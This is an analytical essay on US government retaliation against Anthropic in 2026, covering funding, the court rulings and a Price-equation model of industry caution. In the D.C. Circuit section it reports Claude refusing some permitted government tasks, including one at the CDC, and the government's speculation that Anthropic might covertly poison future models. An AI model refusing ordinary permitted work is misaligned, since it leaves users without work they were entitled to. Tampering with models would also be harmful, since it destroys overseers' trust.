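# Political retaliation and the funding of safety-minded AI developers

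## The question and the argument behind it

Political retaliation against a company is a government's use of its powers to punish the company for its positions or refusals, beyond declining to buy from it. US courts are still deciding whether the leading case in the AI industry fits that description. In March 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) excluded Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, from defence work. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In November Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion from investors (Anthropic, 2026) in the largest share offering on record. The previous record was the roughly $75 billion that the rocket company SpaceX raised in June, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO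 ever* (2026).

These two facts seem to conflict with a common worry about AI safety. The worry is that if a government punishes a company for being careful, investors and skilled staff will leave for less careful rivals, and the industry as a whole will take more risks. The record offering may not refute this, because investors might have paid even more for Anthropic if it had not been in a dispute with its own government.

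### Why AI developers need outside money, and who supplies it

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They need many thousands of specialised chips to train a model, and more to answer users' requests. The industry calls this computing capacity "compute". When it announced its latest fundraising, OpenAI (2026) described a loop in which more compute yields better models, which attract more customers, whose payments buy more compute. But developers have to order chips and data centres well before they know what customers will pay for the models that run on them, so they use outside capital to pay for what revenue doesn't yet cover.

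Anthropic took in $33.24 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, put its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, about 24 times that revenue. By Mowshowitz's count, the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so it needs capital mainly for future spending it has already committed to. Those reserves could also get it through a year in which it struggled to raise money, which a developer that depends on each new funding round could not do.

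Cloud and chip companies supply a large part of the money. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) lists $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, though $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the November offering. Several of these investors are also suppliers, so some of their investment comes back to them as sales. The Decoder's *Claude company Anthropic nears a trillion-dollar valuation* reports that Anthropic has agreements with Google, Broadcom and SpaceX for more than ten gigawatts of computing capacity.

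Venture funds and asset managers invest other people's money, often in companies that have not yet listed on a stock exchange. Four of them (Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia) led the $65 billion funding round that Anthropic closed in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Sovereign funds invest a state's wealth. Singapore's GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, intends to stay invested after the company lists, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in OpenAI. Public shareholders could buy Anthropic's stock on Nasdaq from 19 November 2026. OpenAI has not listed, but it raised over $3 billion from individuals through banks.

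OpenAI and Anthropic share many backers. Altimeter, Amazon, Coatue, D1, Dragoneer, Insight Partners and Sequoia all invested in both OpenAI's March round and Anthropic's May round. An investor who loses faith in one developer may well already own part of its rival.

These investors also cannot easily overrule Anthropic's management. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one share held by the founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the strategic partners' shares carry almost none. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated mission and the people its conduct affects alongside shareholders' financial interest. Investors who dislike one of its safety promises can offer a lower price or decline to invest,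 but they cannot remove the promise by vote.

### Valuation and the cost of capital

A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Anthropic's was $380 billion in February 2026, $965 billion in May and about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. The valuation determines how much of itself a company must sell to raise the cash it needs. Raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, means selling about 7% of the company. Raising the same sum at $380 billion would mean selling about 17%.

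The cost of capital is the yearly return that investors require before they fund a company. Suppose they expect a payment of $100 in ten years. If they require 10% a year, the payment is worth 100/1.10¹⁰ today, or about $39. If political trouble makes them require 15%, it is worth 100/1.15¹⁰, or about $25, even though the expected payment has not changed. The effect is larger for payments further in the future, and most of the profits investors hope to see from AI developers are years away. A government's hostility can therefore lower a company's valuation both by reducing the profits investors expect and by raising the return they require for bearing the risk.

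### Usage restrictions and development commitments

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to limit how it builds or releases its AI, or how customers may use it. Some are usage restrictions, which bar customers from certain uses, as Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons does. Others are development commitments, which cover how the developer trains, tests or delays models, whoever the customer is. For example, Anthropic had promised never to release catastrophically harmful AI, but it had withdrawn that promise by March 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported the withdrawal in the same issue as the exclusion from defence work.

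The government objected to Anthropic's usage restrictions, and Anthropic kept them. By the Center for AI Safety's account, Anthropic dropped its release promise because its competitors were not going to stop, and holding back alone would have left it behind without making the world much safer. The two events therefore don't show that the government frightened Anthropic into lowering its standards. A developer can be strict about customers and lax about its own research, or the reverse, so calling a company "safety-minded" means little without specifying which promises are being compared, and with which company's.

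### The five premises

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, gives the fullest version of the economic argument in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*. It argues that investors fund long, expensive projects on two assumptions, that the parties to a contract will honour it and that the government will not expropriate their assets. If a government violates either assumption, R Street argues, companies change how they behave, and other AI developers learn that safety limits are negotiable under enough pressure. Quartz's *Can the U.S. win an AI arms race against China* makes the argument in terms of a risk premium, the extra return investors demand for taking on risk. It argues that if Washington punishes companies for political reasons, the premium on American AI starts to resemble the one on Chinese AI.

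People concerned with AI safety have more at stake than investment. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage from the document that sets out Claude's values, in which Anthropic justifies its existence with what it calls a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company reasons, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the field to others. That bet fails if a government can deprive such a developer of money and people.

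Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Governments punish restraint as such, and not some other fault or quarrel.
2. The punishment makes the restrained company worth less to investors than it would have been.
3. Capital therefore moves to the company's rivals.
4. Skilled staff move to them too.
5. The rivals are less cautious, or the punished company gives way, so the industry becomes less cautious.

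Some of the premises could be true while others are false. Investors have a reason to move their money only if the punishment has made the company less attractive to them, but employees might leave while investors stay. A company might also give in to a threat before any investors or employees leave. Even if Anthropic lost neither money nor staff, its rivals could still have concluded that restrictions are dangerous and quietly dropped their own.

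### What would count for and against each premise

Officials' own words are one kind of evidence that a government punishes restraint as such. Duffy cites a senior defence official in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* who told the news site Axios, before the talks collapsed, that the Pentagon would "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand". Court findings are another kind, but the courts have split. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a federal district court ruled in August 2026 that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the exclusion in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

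Comparing companies would be more informative than either. If the government punishes restraint, it should treat other developers with the same restrictions the same way. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks failed, and according to the R Street Institute, the deal ruled out the same two uses. If the terms are equivalent, the restrictions alone cannot explain the penalty. Personal or partisan hostility might explain it. Quartz describes a memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the company had not donated to President Trump. The government gives a different reason. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of war, said that someone might subvert the loyalties of Anthropic's models and cause sabotage during a military operation. Evidence that officials had this fear before the negotiations broke down would count heavily against the first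 premise.

The claim about value is harder to test, because nobody can observe what investors would have paid had there been no dispute. Economists usually use an event study, which compares how an asset's price moved around a piece of news with how it was expected to move. Anthropic had no daily share price until November 2026, so there are only indirect signs for the events of the spring, such as the terms of private funding rounds or the company's sales compared with its rivals'. Lost customers would support the premise. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes the research firm Gartner, which told businesses in June that unpredictable government interventions were now a risk of relying on an AI supplier. Customers who came to Anthropic because it had refused the Pentagon would be evidence against the premise.

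Anthropic's own warnings are weaker evidence than they look. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, and that the company might face investigations or worse treatment in government contracts. But companies that sell shares have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, and such a list doesn't show how large the risks are. The offering is also ambiguous evidence. Suppose investors would have paid $90 a share without the dispute, instead of the $83 they paid. The dispute would then have reduced the amount Anthropic raised by about $7.7 billion, and the offering would still have broken the record.

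A large funding round at a rival does not by itself show that capital moved there from Anthropic. OpenAI closed its $122 billion round less than four weeks after the Pentagon's announcement, but Bloomberg notes that the financing had been in preparation for months. Better evidence would be an investor who cut a planned stake in Anthropic and increased one elsewhere, or a change in the two companies' relative funding terms that began with the news. Shifts in sales are also evidence, and Duffy reports that several defence contractors had started to switch to other AI suppliers within days. Investors might instead conclude that every American developer had become riskier, which would count against the premise. Some of the money would then go abroad or into other industries, and Anthropic's rivals would lose too.

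It is unclear whether retaliation makes it harder or easier for a company to hire and keep staff. A rise in departures to rivals after March 2026, beyond the industry's normal turnover, would support the premise that it makes this harder, as would candidates turning down offers because of the dispute. The government could also affect staffing directly, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus of unfavourable visa decisions for its employees. But according to Quartz, some Anthropic investors who were annoyed with Amodei's handling of the Pentagon acknowledged to Reuters that giving in could alienate employees and customers drawn to the company by its stance. If they are right, a punished company may find hiring easier while it refuses to give in.

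Testing the last premise requires a standard for caution that the researcher sets before looking at where the money and people went. The evidence supports the premise if the companies that benefited have weaker commitments by that standard, or if developers drop usage restrictions and cite the government's conduct as the reason. An academic quoted by Northeastern Global News (2026) predicted the latter, saying that companies may hesitate to develop guardrails if these could shut them out of government markets. OpenAI's contract is a difficult case. On paper it contains the restrictions that Anthropic wanted, but the Center for AI Safety notes that sceptics think its wording is vague enough to permit surveillance, and Duffy points out that OpenAI can enforce the contract only by walking away, as Anthropic did. If developers were already loosening their commitments for competitive reasons,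 that does not support the premise unless the loosening sped up after the punishment.

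## The US government's measures against Anthropic and whether they punished restraint

The two courts that split over the measures against Anthropic agree on most of the facts but disagree about the government's motive. The district judge in San Francisco found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public. The appeals court majority in Washington found that they had removed a supplier whose terms the military could not accept. Whether these measures support the premise that governments punish restraint as such depends partly on which court is right. It also depends on what kind of restraint Anthropic was showing, which neither court needed to decide.

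### From the 2025 contract to the exclusion

US intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which relies mostly on undisputed facts. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had regarded those terms as a security risk.

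That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the undersecretary handling the talks, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, not only Anthropic's.

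Meanwhile a dispute had begun over the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of the appeals ruling, media reports in the court record describe Anthropic raising concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about its technology's role in the raid. Michael later wrote that the episode made him wonder whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon took any action against the company, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to the use of its technology in the raid.

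Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national defence. He would use the Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's head of policy described both threats in a court declaration, and the government did not dispute that description. Hegseth went ahead with the designation and did not use the Act.

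Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

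Agencies began cutting off access the same day, and the written justification came afterwards. Michael finished a four-page memorandum on Monday 2 March, one business day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

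### What the two statutes permit

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes that define the phrase differently. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (below, "the Pentagon statute"), covers only the Pentagon's national security systems. Congress wrote it out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (below, "the 2018 Act"), is available to federal agencies generally. Judge Gregory Katsas set out its terms in the D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

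| | Pentagon statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, data extraction, or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| What the agency may do | Exclude the supplier from national security systems, including as a subcontractor | Bar the agency's own contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts for the agency's work |
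| Main safeguards | Written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available; explanation to Congress | The same kind of written finding; notice to the supplier and a chance to reply, which the agency may delay if the matter is urgent |
| Who reviews it | In this case, the district court in San Francisco | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Judge Lin struck down the designation on 27 August 2026 | The panel upheld the designation, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |

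Neither statute permits what Hegseth announced. If a manufacturer sells aircraft parts to the Air Force and also uses Claude to answer questions from its airline customers, the Pentagon can use these laws to keep Claude out of the systems and work it buys, but not to stop the manufacturer from using Claude to serve the airlines. Hegseth's post forbade both. In court, the government conceded that the wider ban had no statutory basis and did not defend it, but its lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by giving no new contracts to companies that ignored it.

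Anthropic challenged the measures in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin suspended the President's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the Pentagon statute, so the ban on all business with Anthropic was in force for just under four weeks. Her order did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the combined effect was that Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work. The final rulings in August and September left these limits in place.

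### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

The First Amendment protects speech against government punishment. Under the test Lin applied, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

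Lin found the motive partly in what officials had written. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memorandum had a more formal purpose, but he too complained about publicity, writing that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought it telling that Hegseth had announced the penalty on social media before his staff began the formal process of justifying it. She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company.

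Lin also found no sign that officials had feared sabotage before the dispute began. No document in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The only supporting document from before the announcement was a contractor's due diligence report, dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and Lin found no evidence in it of the risks the government claimed.

The government's technical case also weakened during the litigation. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses explained that once the company hands over a model for use on Pentagon systems, it cannot access, alter or shut down that copy. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies would test before approving. The government offered no evidence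 against this account and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. But it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, so its case had to rest on a loss of trust in the company.

Officials' later conduct made the fear of sabotage harder to believe. Michael sought a deal with Anthropic one day after Hegseth signed the designation. In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and according to news reports the National Security Agency had started to deploy it. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would seek such help from a company it thought might sabotage its systems.

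Lin also found that the designation did not meet the Pentagon statute's requirements. In her view, Congress had aimed the law at covert attacks, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written it instead. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measures, although the statute requires them to.

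The judge did not accept all of Anthropic's arguments. She rejected its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action, or none at all. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit's finding of a security risk

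Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, the majority in Washington, applied the 2018 Act, which has the broader definition, and read "manipulate" to include openly limiting what a product will do. Bot Mutiny quotes Katsas as writing that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the D.C. Circuit found that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. The majority also cited the dispute over the overseas operation and concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for doubting whether Claude would perform as needed.

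Anthropic cannot reach models already on military systems, but this did not persuade the majority, because the Pentagon will need new versions and Anthropic shapes each one through training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The evidence of past refusals is weaker than that possibility suggests. The one refusal that Lin's order describes involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the commercial version of Claude, not the version for national security customers. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

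On free speech, the majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion was a serious harm, but it found no causal link between them. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas conceded that the language of Hegseth's post was "pungent", but he read the post as a complaint about that refusal.

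The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, received a response and refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority held that an earlier hearing would not have changed the outcome.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only acts meant to subvert or deceive. According to Bot Mutiny, she thought Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She did not rule on the free speech claim because she thought the 2018 Act did not authorise the exclusion.

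The two judgments conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower Pentagon statute. A company that is not an adversary intent on subversion can still be a person who "manipulates" a product in the majority's sense. The courts directly disagree about causation, on which they drew opposite conclusions from largely the same sequence of events.

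The dates do not fully support either account. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, so the refusal cannot have prompted the threat. He also tied the threat to a contract term, and both facts favour the D.C. Circuit's account. But Anthropic's disagreement with the Pentagon had been in the news since January, and Amodei had given the *New York Times* an interview about it on 12 February, so earlier criticism could still have hardened officials' response. The majority's point about Anthropic's years of advocacy only partly answers this, because general advocacy for AI safety is different from publicly criticising the Pentagon during a negotiation.

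Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition of 13 October that the majority has given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about which conduct counts as a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, contends that the majority relied on a dictionary even though the records of Congress's deliberations point to a different kind of threat.

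The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three is a small number of cases on which to base a prediction. Unless the court acts, the designation under the 2018 Act stays in force.

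### Separating retaliation from ordinary purchasing

A government declines to buy when it rejects a product or its terms but does not interfere with sales to other customers. It excludes a supplier for security reasons when it keeps a product out of its own systems, including those its contractors build, because of a danger it can describe. It punishes speech when it imposes a burden that it would not have imposed on a company that kept quiet. It regulates a dangerous product when it restricts what a company may do with the product because of the product's capabilities.

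One government action can have features of several of these, so the label officials give it does not settle the matter. It helps to ask how far the burden extends beyond where the danger lies, whether officials recorded their concern before the quarrel began, what the company could have done to avoid the burden, and whether another company with the same product and terms would have faced it.

By these standards, the demand for "any lawful use" terms was ordinary purchasing, since a buyer may set its terms and Hegseth set the same ones for every AI supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. If the Pentagon had accepted and done nothing else, it would not have retaliated in the sense used here.

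Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic counts as punishment, whether officials were angrier about the company's refusal or the publicity. The ban covered work with no connection to the military, and the government could not name a law that allowed it. A contractor's use of Claude for unrelated work could not put soldiers in danger, so the ban's only clear effect was to hurt Anthropic.

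The President's order is a harder case, but it is better described as punishment. The executive branch can choose its software, and the agencies told Lin that they were merely doing "internal IT housekeeping". A president might also reasonably want all agencies to drop an unreliable supplier at the same time. But the order covered bodies such as the housing finance regulator, which runs no military operations, and it ruled out any future business. Agencies cited the order, not problems with Claude, when they cut off access. The President also made political insults and threatened criminal consequences. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on this order or on the contractor ban.

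The designation under the 2018 Act is the hardest to classify, because the government has a serious case for it. A commander who plans an operation around software has to know it will work. Nobody can inspect a large AI model and list everything it will refuse to do, and Anthropic trains Claude to weigh requests against values the company has chosen. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. Letting the contract expire might not have solved this problem, since other contractors build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the vendor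 intends no sabotage.

This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being hostile or dishonest, and it fits the designation's scope, which covers the Pentagon and work done for it but leaves the company's other business alone. The argument is harder to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum. He first used the designation as a bargaining threat, offering to drop it if Anthropic signed the new terms. Signing would have removed the contractual restrictions, but it would not have changed how Anthropic trains Claude, and the government later told Lin that the company might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. If that danger would have remained after Anthropic signed, it cannot fully explain a designation that signing would have prevented.

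The designation under the Pentagon statute had a similar reach but a weaker basis, because it required the government to treat Anthropic as a potential adversary, and Lin found nothing to support that. The threat to use the Defense Production Act fits none of the four categories well, because Hegseth would have forced Anthropic to sell rather than excluding it as a dangerous supplier. The threat was still an attempt to use state power against a company for refusing, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude was too risky to keep.

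In June 2026 the government also placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. These controls have since ended. Export controls restrict which foreign buyers may receive a product, usually because of what it can do, so in form this was regulation of a dangerous product. Neither court's ruling covers it. It would look like retaliation if the government had left equally capable models from other companies alone, or had tied the controls to the Pentagon dispute. Their timing, three months after the designation, is weak evidence of retaliation because the White House had been discussing cooperation on Mythos in the meantime. Export controls also make a developer distribute its models less widely, so they are a poor example of a government punishing caution.

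### Which restraint the government objected to

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about usage restrictions and public criticism, not development commitments. Hegseth wanted more access to Claude, and the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for years while the company described safety as its central purpose. The case therefore supports a narrower premise than the original one, which is that a government used powers beyond choosing what to buy against a developer that refused to lift two restrictions on military use and publicly defended that refusal. An investor can't infer from this that a developer would face similar treatment for slowing its research.

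The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply beyond this dispute. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to change a contract, and according to Lin the company had no technical way to enforce the two restrictions in it. But the majority also relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. Developers commonly train models to refuse harmful requests from any customer. If the ruling stands, an agency that finds such refusals inconvenient could cite them as evidence of a supply chain risk. It would still have to show that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security, but not that the supplier had bad intent.

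The government's victory in Washington damages the premise more than its defeat in San Francisco does. Lin found that officials were punishing public criticism, so they might have tolerated a developer that kept the same limits quietly. The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic's refusal itself was the cause. In April, all three of its judges, including Henderson, had already called the refusal the "impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The majority denied that this made the exclusion a punishment, but a company deciding whether to keep a usage restriction has reason to care about being excluded either way.

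Politics complicates both accounts. Amodei told his staff that the company was out of favour because it had kept its restrictions, backed AI regulation and failed to support Trump. A single case can't show how much each reason mattered. The government might have compromised with a developer that had the same restrictions but better political relations, or ended its contract more quietly. On Lin's account, other AI companies could conclude that it is safer to keep their limits out of the news, but on the D.C. Circuit's, that would not protect them if they sold to the Pentagon and refused its terms.

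## Selection between developers and change within them

If other AI companies read the two judgments and drop their own limits, the industry will become less cautious even if no investor moves money. This would be adaptation, in which the industry's average caution changes because companies alter their own commitments. Selection changes that average when capital, staff or sales move between companies. One act of retaliation can cause both, but they need different remedies. A wealthy backer can offset selection by replacing the money a punished company has lost, but that would not reassure a rival that fears being punished next.

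### Splitting a change in average caution

Give each developer a caution score z, using a yardstick that stays fixed, and let s be its share of the industry's capital. The industry's average caution is the sum of every developer's share times its score. If s′ and z′ are the share and score at a later date, the average has changed by

Σ(s′ − s)z + Σs′(z′ − z)

The left-hand sum measures selection because it adds up the changes in the companies' shares, each weighted by the company's old score. The right-hand sum measures adaptation because it adds up the changes in their scores, each weighted by the company's new share.

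This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. *The 'algebra of evolution'*, a study of body mass in wild birds, explains that the average of any trait depends on how common each class of individual is and on the trait's value within each class, so any change in the average must come from one or the other. *Price's equation made clear* points out that the equation is a mathematical identity and doesn't predict anything. It can show how much of a fall in caution came from shifting money, but not why the money shifted.

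Take an invented industry with three developers, A, B and C.

| | At the start | Money leaves A | Money moves to A, but A loosens its commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% of capital, score 8 | 30%, score 8 | 50%, score 6 |
| B | 40%, score 5 | 45%, score 5 | 35%, score 5 |
| C | 20%, score 2 | 25%, score 2 | 15%, score 2 |
| Average caution | 5.60 | 5.15 | 5.05 |
| Change due to selection | | −0.45 | +0.45 |
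| Change due to adaptation | | 0 | −1.00 |

When investors leave A, the average falls by 0.45, entirely through selection. When they favour A but A's score drops to 6, the average falls further, to 5.05, even though money moved towards the most cautious company. Someone who tracked only the funding would think the industry had become safer. A is still the most cautious developer, so a ranking of the companies wouldn't reveal the decline either.

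The split depends slightly on a convention. An analyst could instead calculate the shift in shares using the new scores and the change in scores using the old shares. In the last column, selection would then be +0.25 and adaptation −0.80. The total is −0.55 either way, but the two conventions differ in how they count A's loosening of its commitments while it was growing. Two estimates of selection are directly comparable only if they use the same convention.

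An average based on shares also ignores the size of the industry. If total investment doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion while the share of C, the least cautious developer, falls from 20% to 15%, C has $30 billion to spend instead of $20 billion. The average can therefore improve while C becomes better able to build something dangerous. And if retaliation scares investors away from every American developer equally, the developers' shares do not change.

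### Companies that nobody founds

Retaliation could also stop people from founding safety-minded companies. This effect is neither selection nor adaptation, since a company that doesn't exist has no capital or commitments to change. Suppose a fourth developer with a score of 9 would have attracted 10% of the invented industry's capital, drawn from the other three in proportion to their size. It would have raised the average from 5.60 to 5.94. If its founders see what happened to A and decide not to start the company, the average stays at 5.60 and both sums in the equation are zero.

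Researchers would have to look for this effect in the number and type of new companies, which can change for reasons other than retaliation. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), for example, shows that companies may delay entering an AI market to learn from their rivals' experiments for free. Founders might also start a company without the restrictions that caused A's trouble. The industry would then gain a low-scoring company, and the equation would need an extra term for it because a newcomer has no earlier score to compare with.

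### Why selection pressure needs a counterfactual

Selection pressure is the part of selection that retaliation causes. To measure it, a researcher has to compare companies' actual shares with the shares they would have had without retaliation.

In the table's last column, A's share grew from 40% to 50%. Suppose the government had been punishing A throughout, and that without the punishment A would have reached 60%, with B at 30% and C at 10%. Selection would then have raised average caution by 0.90 instead of 0.45, so the selection pressure from the punishment was −0.45, even though A's share grew. Anthropic's record share offering is similarly ambiguous, because it doesn't show how much the company would have raised without political retaliation.

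It is just as easy to blame the punishment when a punished company loses share because a rival released a better model that month. Growth usually depends on several characteristics, and the effect of one can hide the effect of another. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe use a version of the Price equation to separate these effects. If the most cautious developer also makes the best tool for programmers, its sales may rise despite a real penalty on caution. A simple comparison of caution and growth would then suggest that the market rewards caution, when customers were paying for the programming tool.

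Attributing adaptation to the government also requires a counterfactual. If A had already planned to loosen its commitments to keep up with B, the government is not responsible for the whole drop from 8 to 6.

### What market selection requires

The idea that markets select among companies is older than the AI industry. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian argued that economists could predict how an industry would change without assuming that managers know how to maximise profit. Companies that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller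 has changed route.

In the argument about retaliation, the government makes money easier to get for developers that were already less cautious. This is enough to lower the industry's average caution, even if no developer changes its policies.

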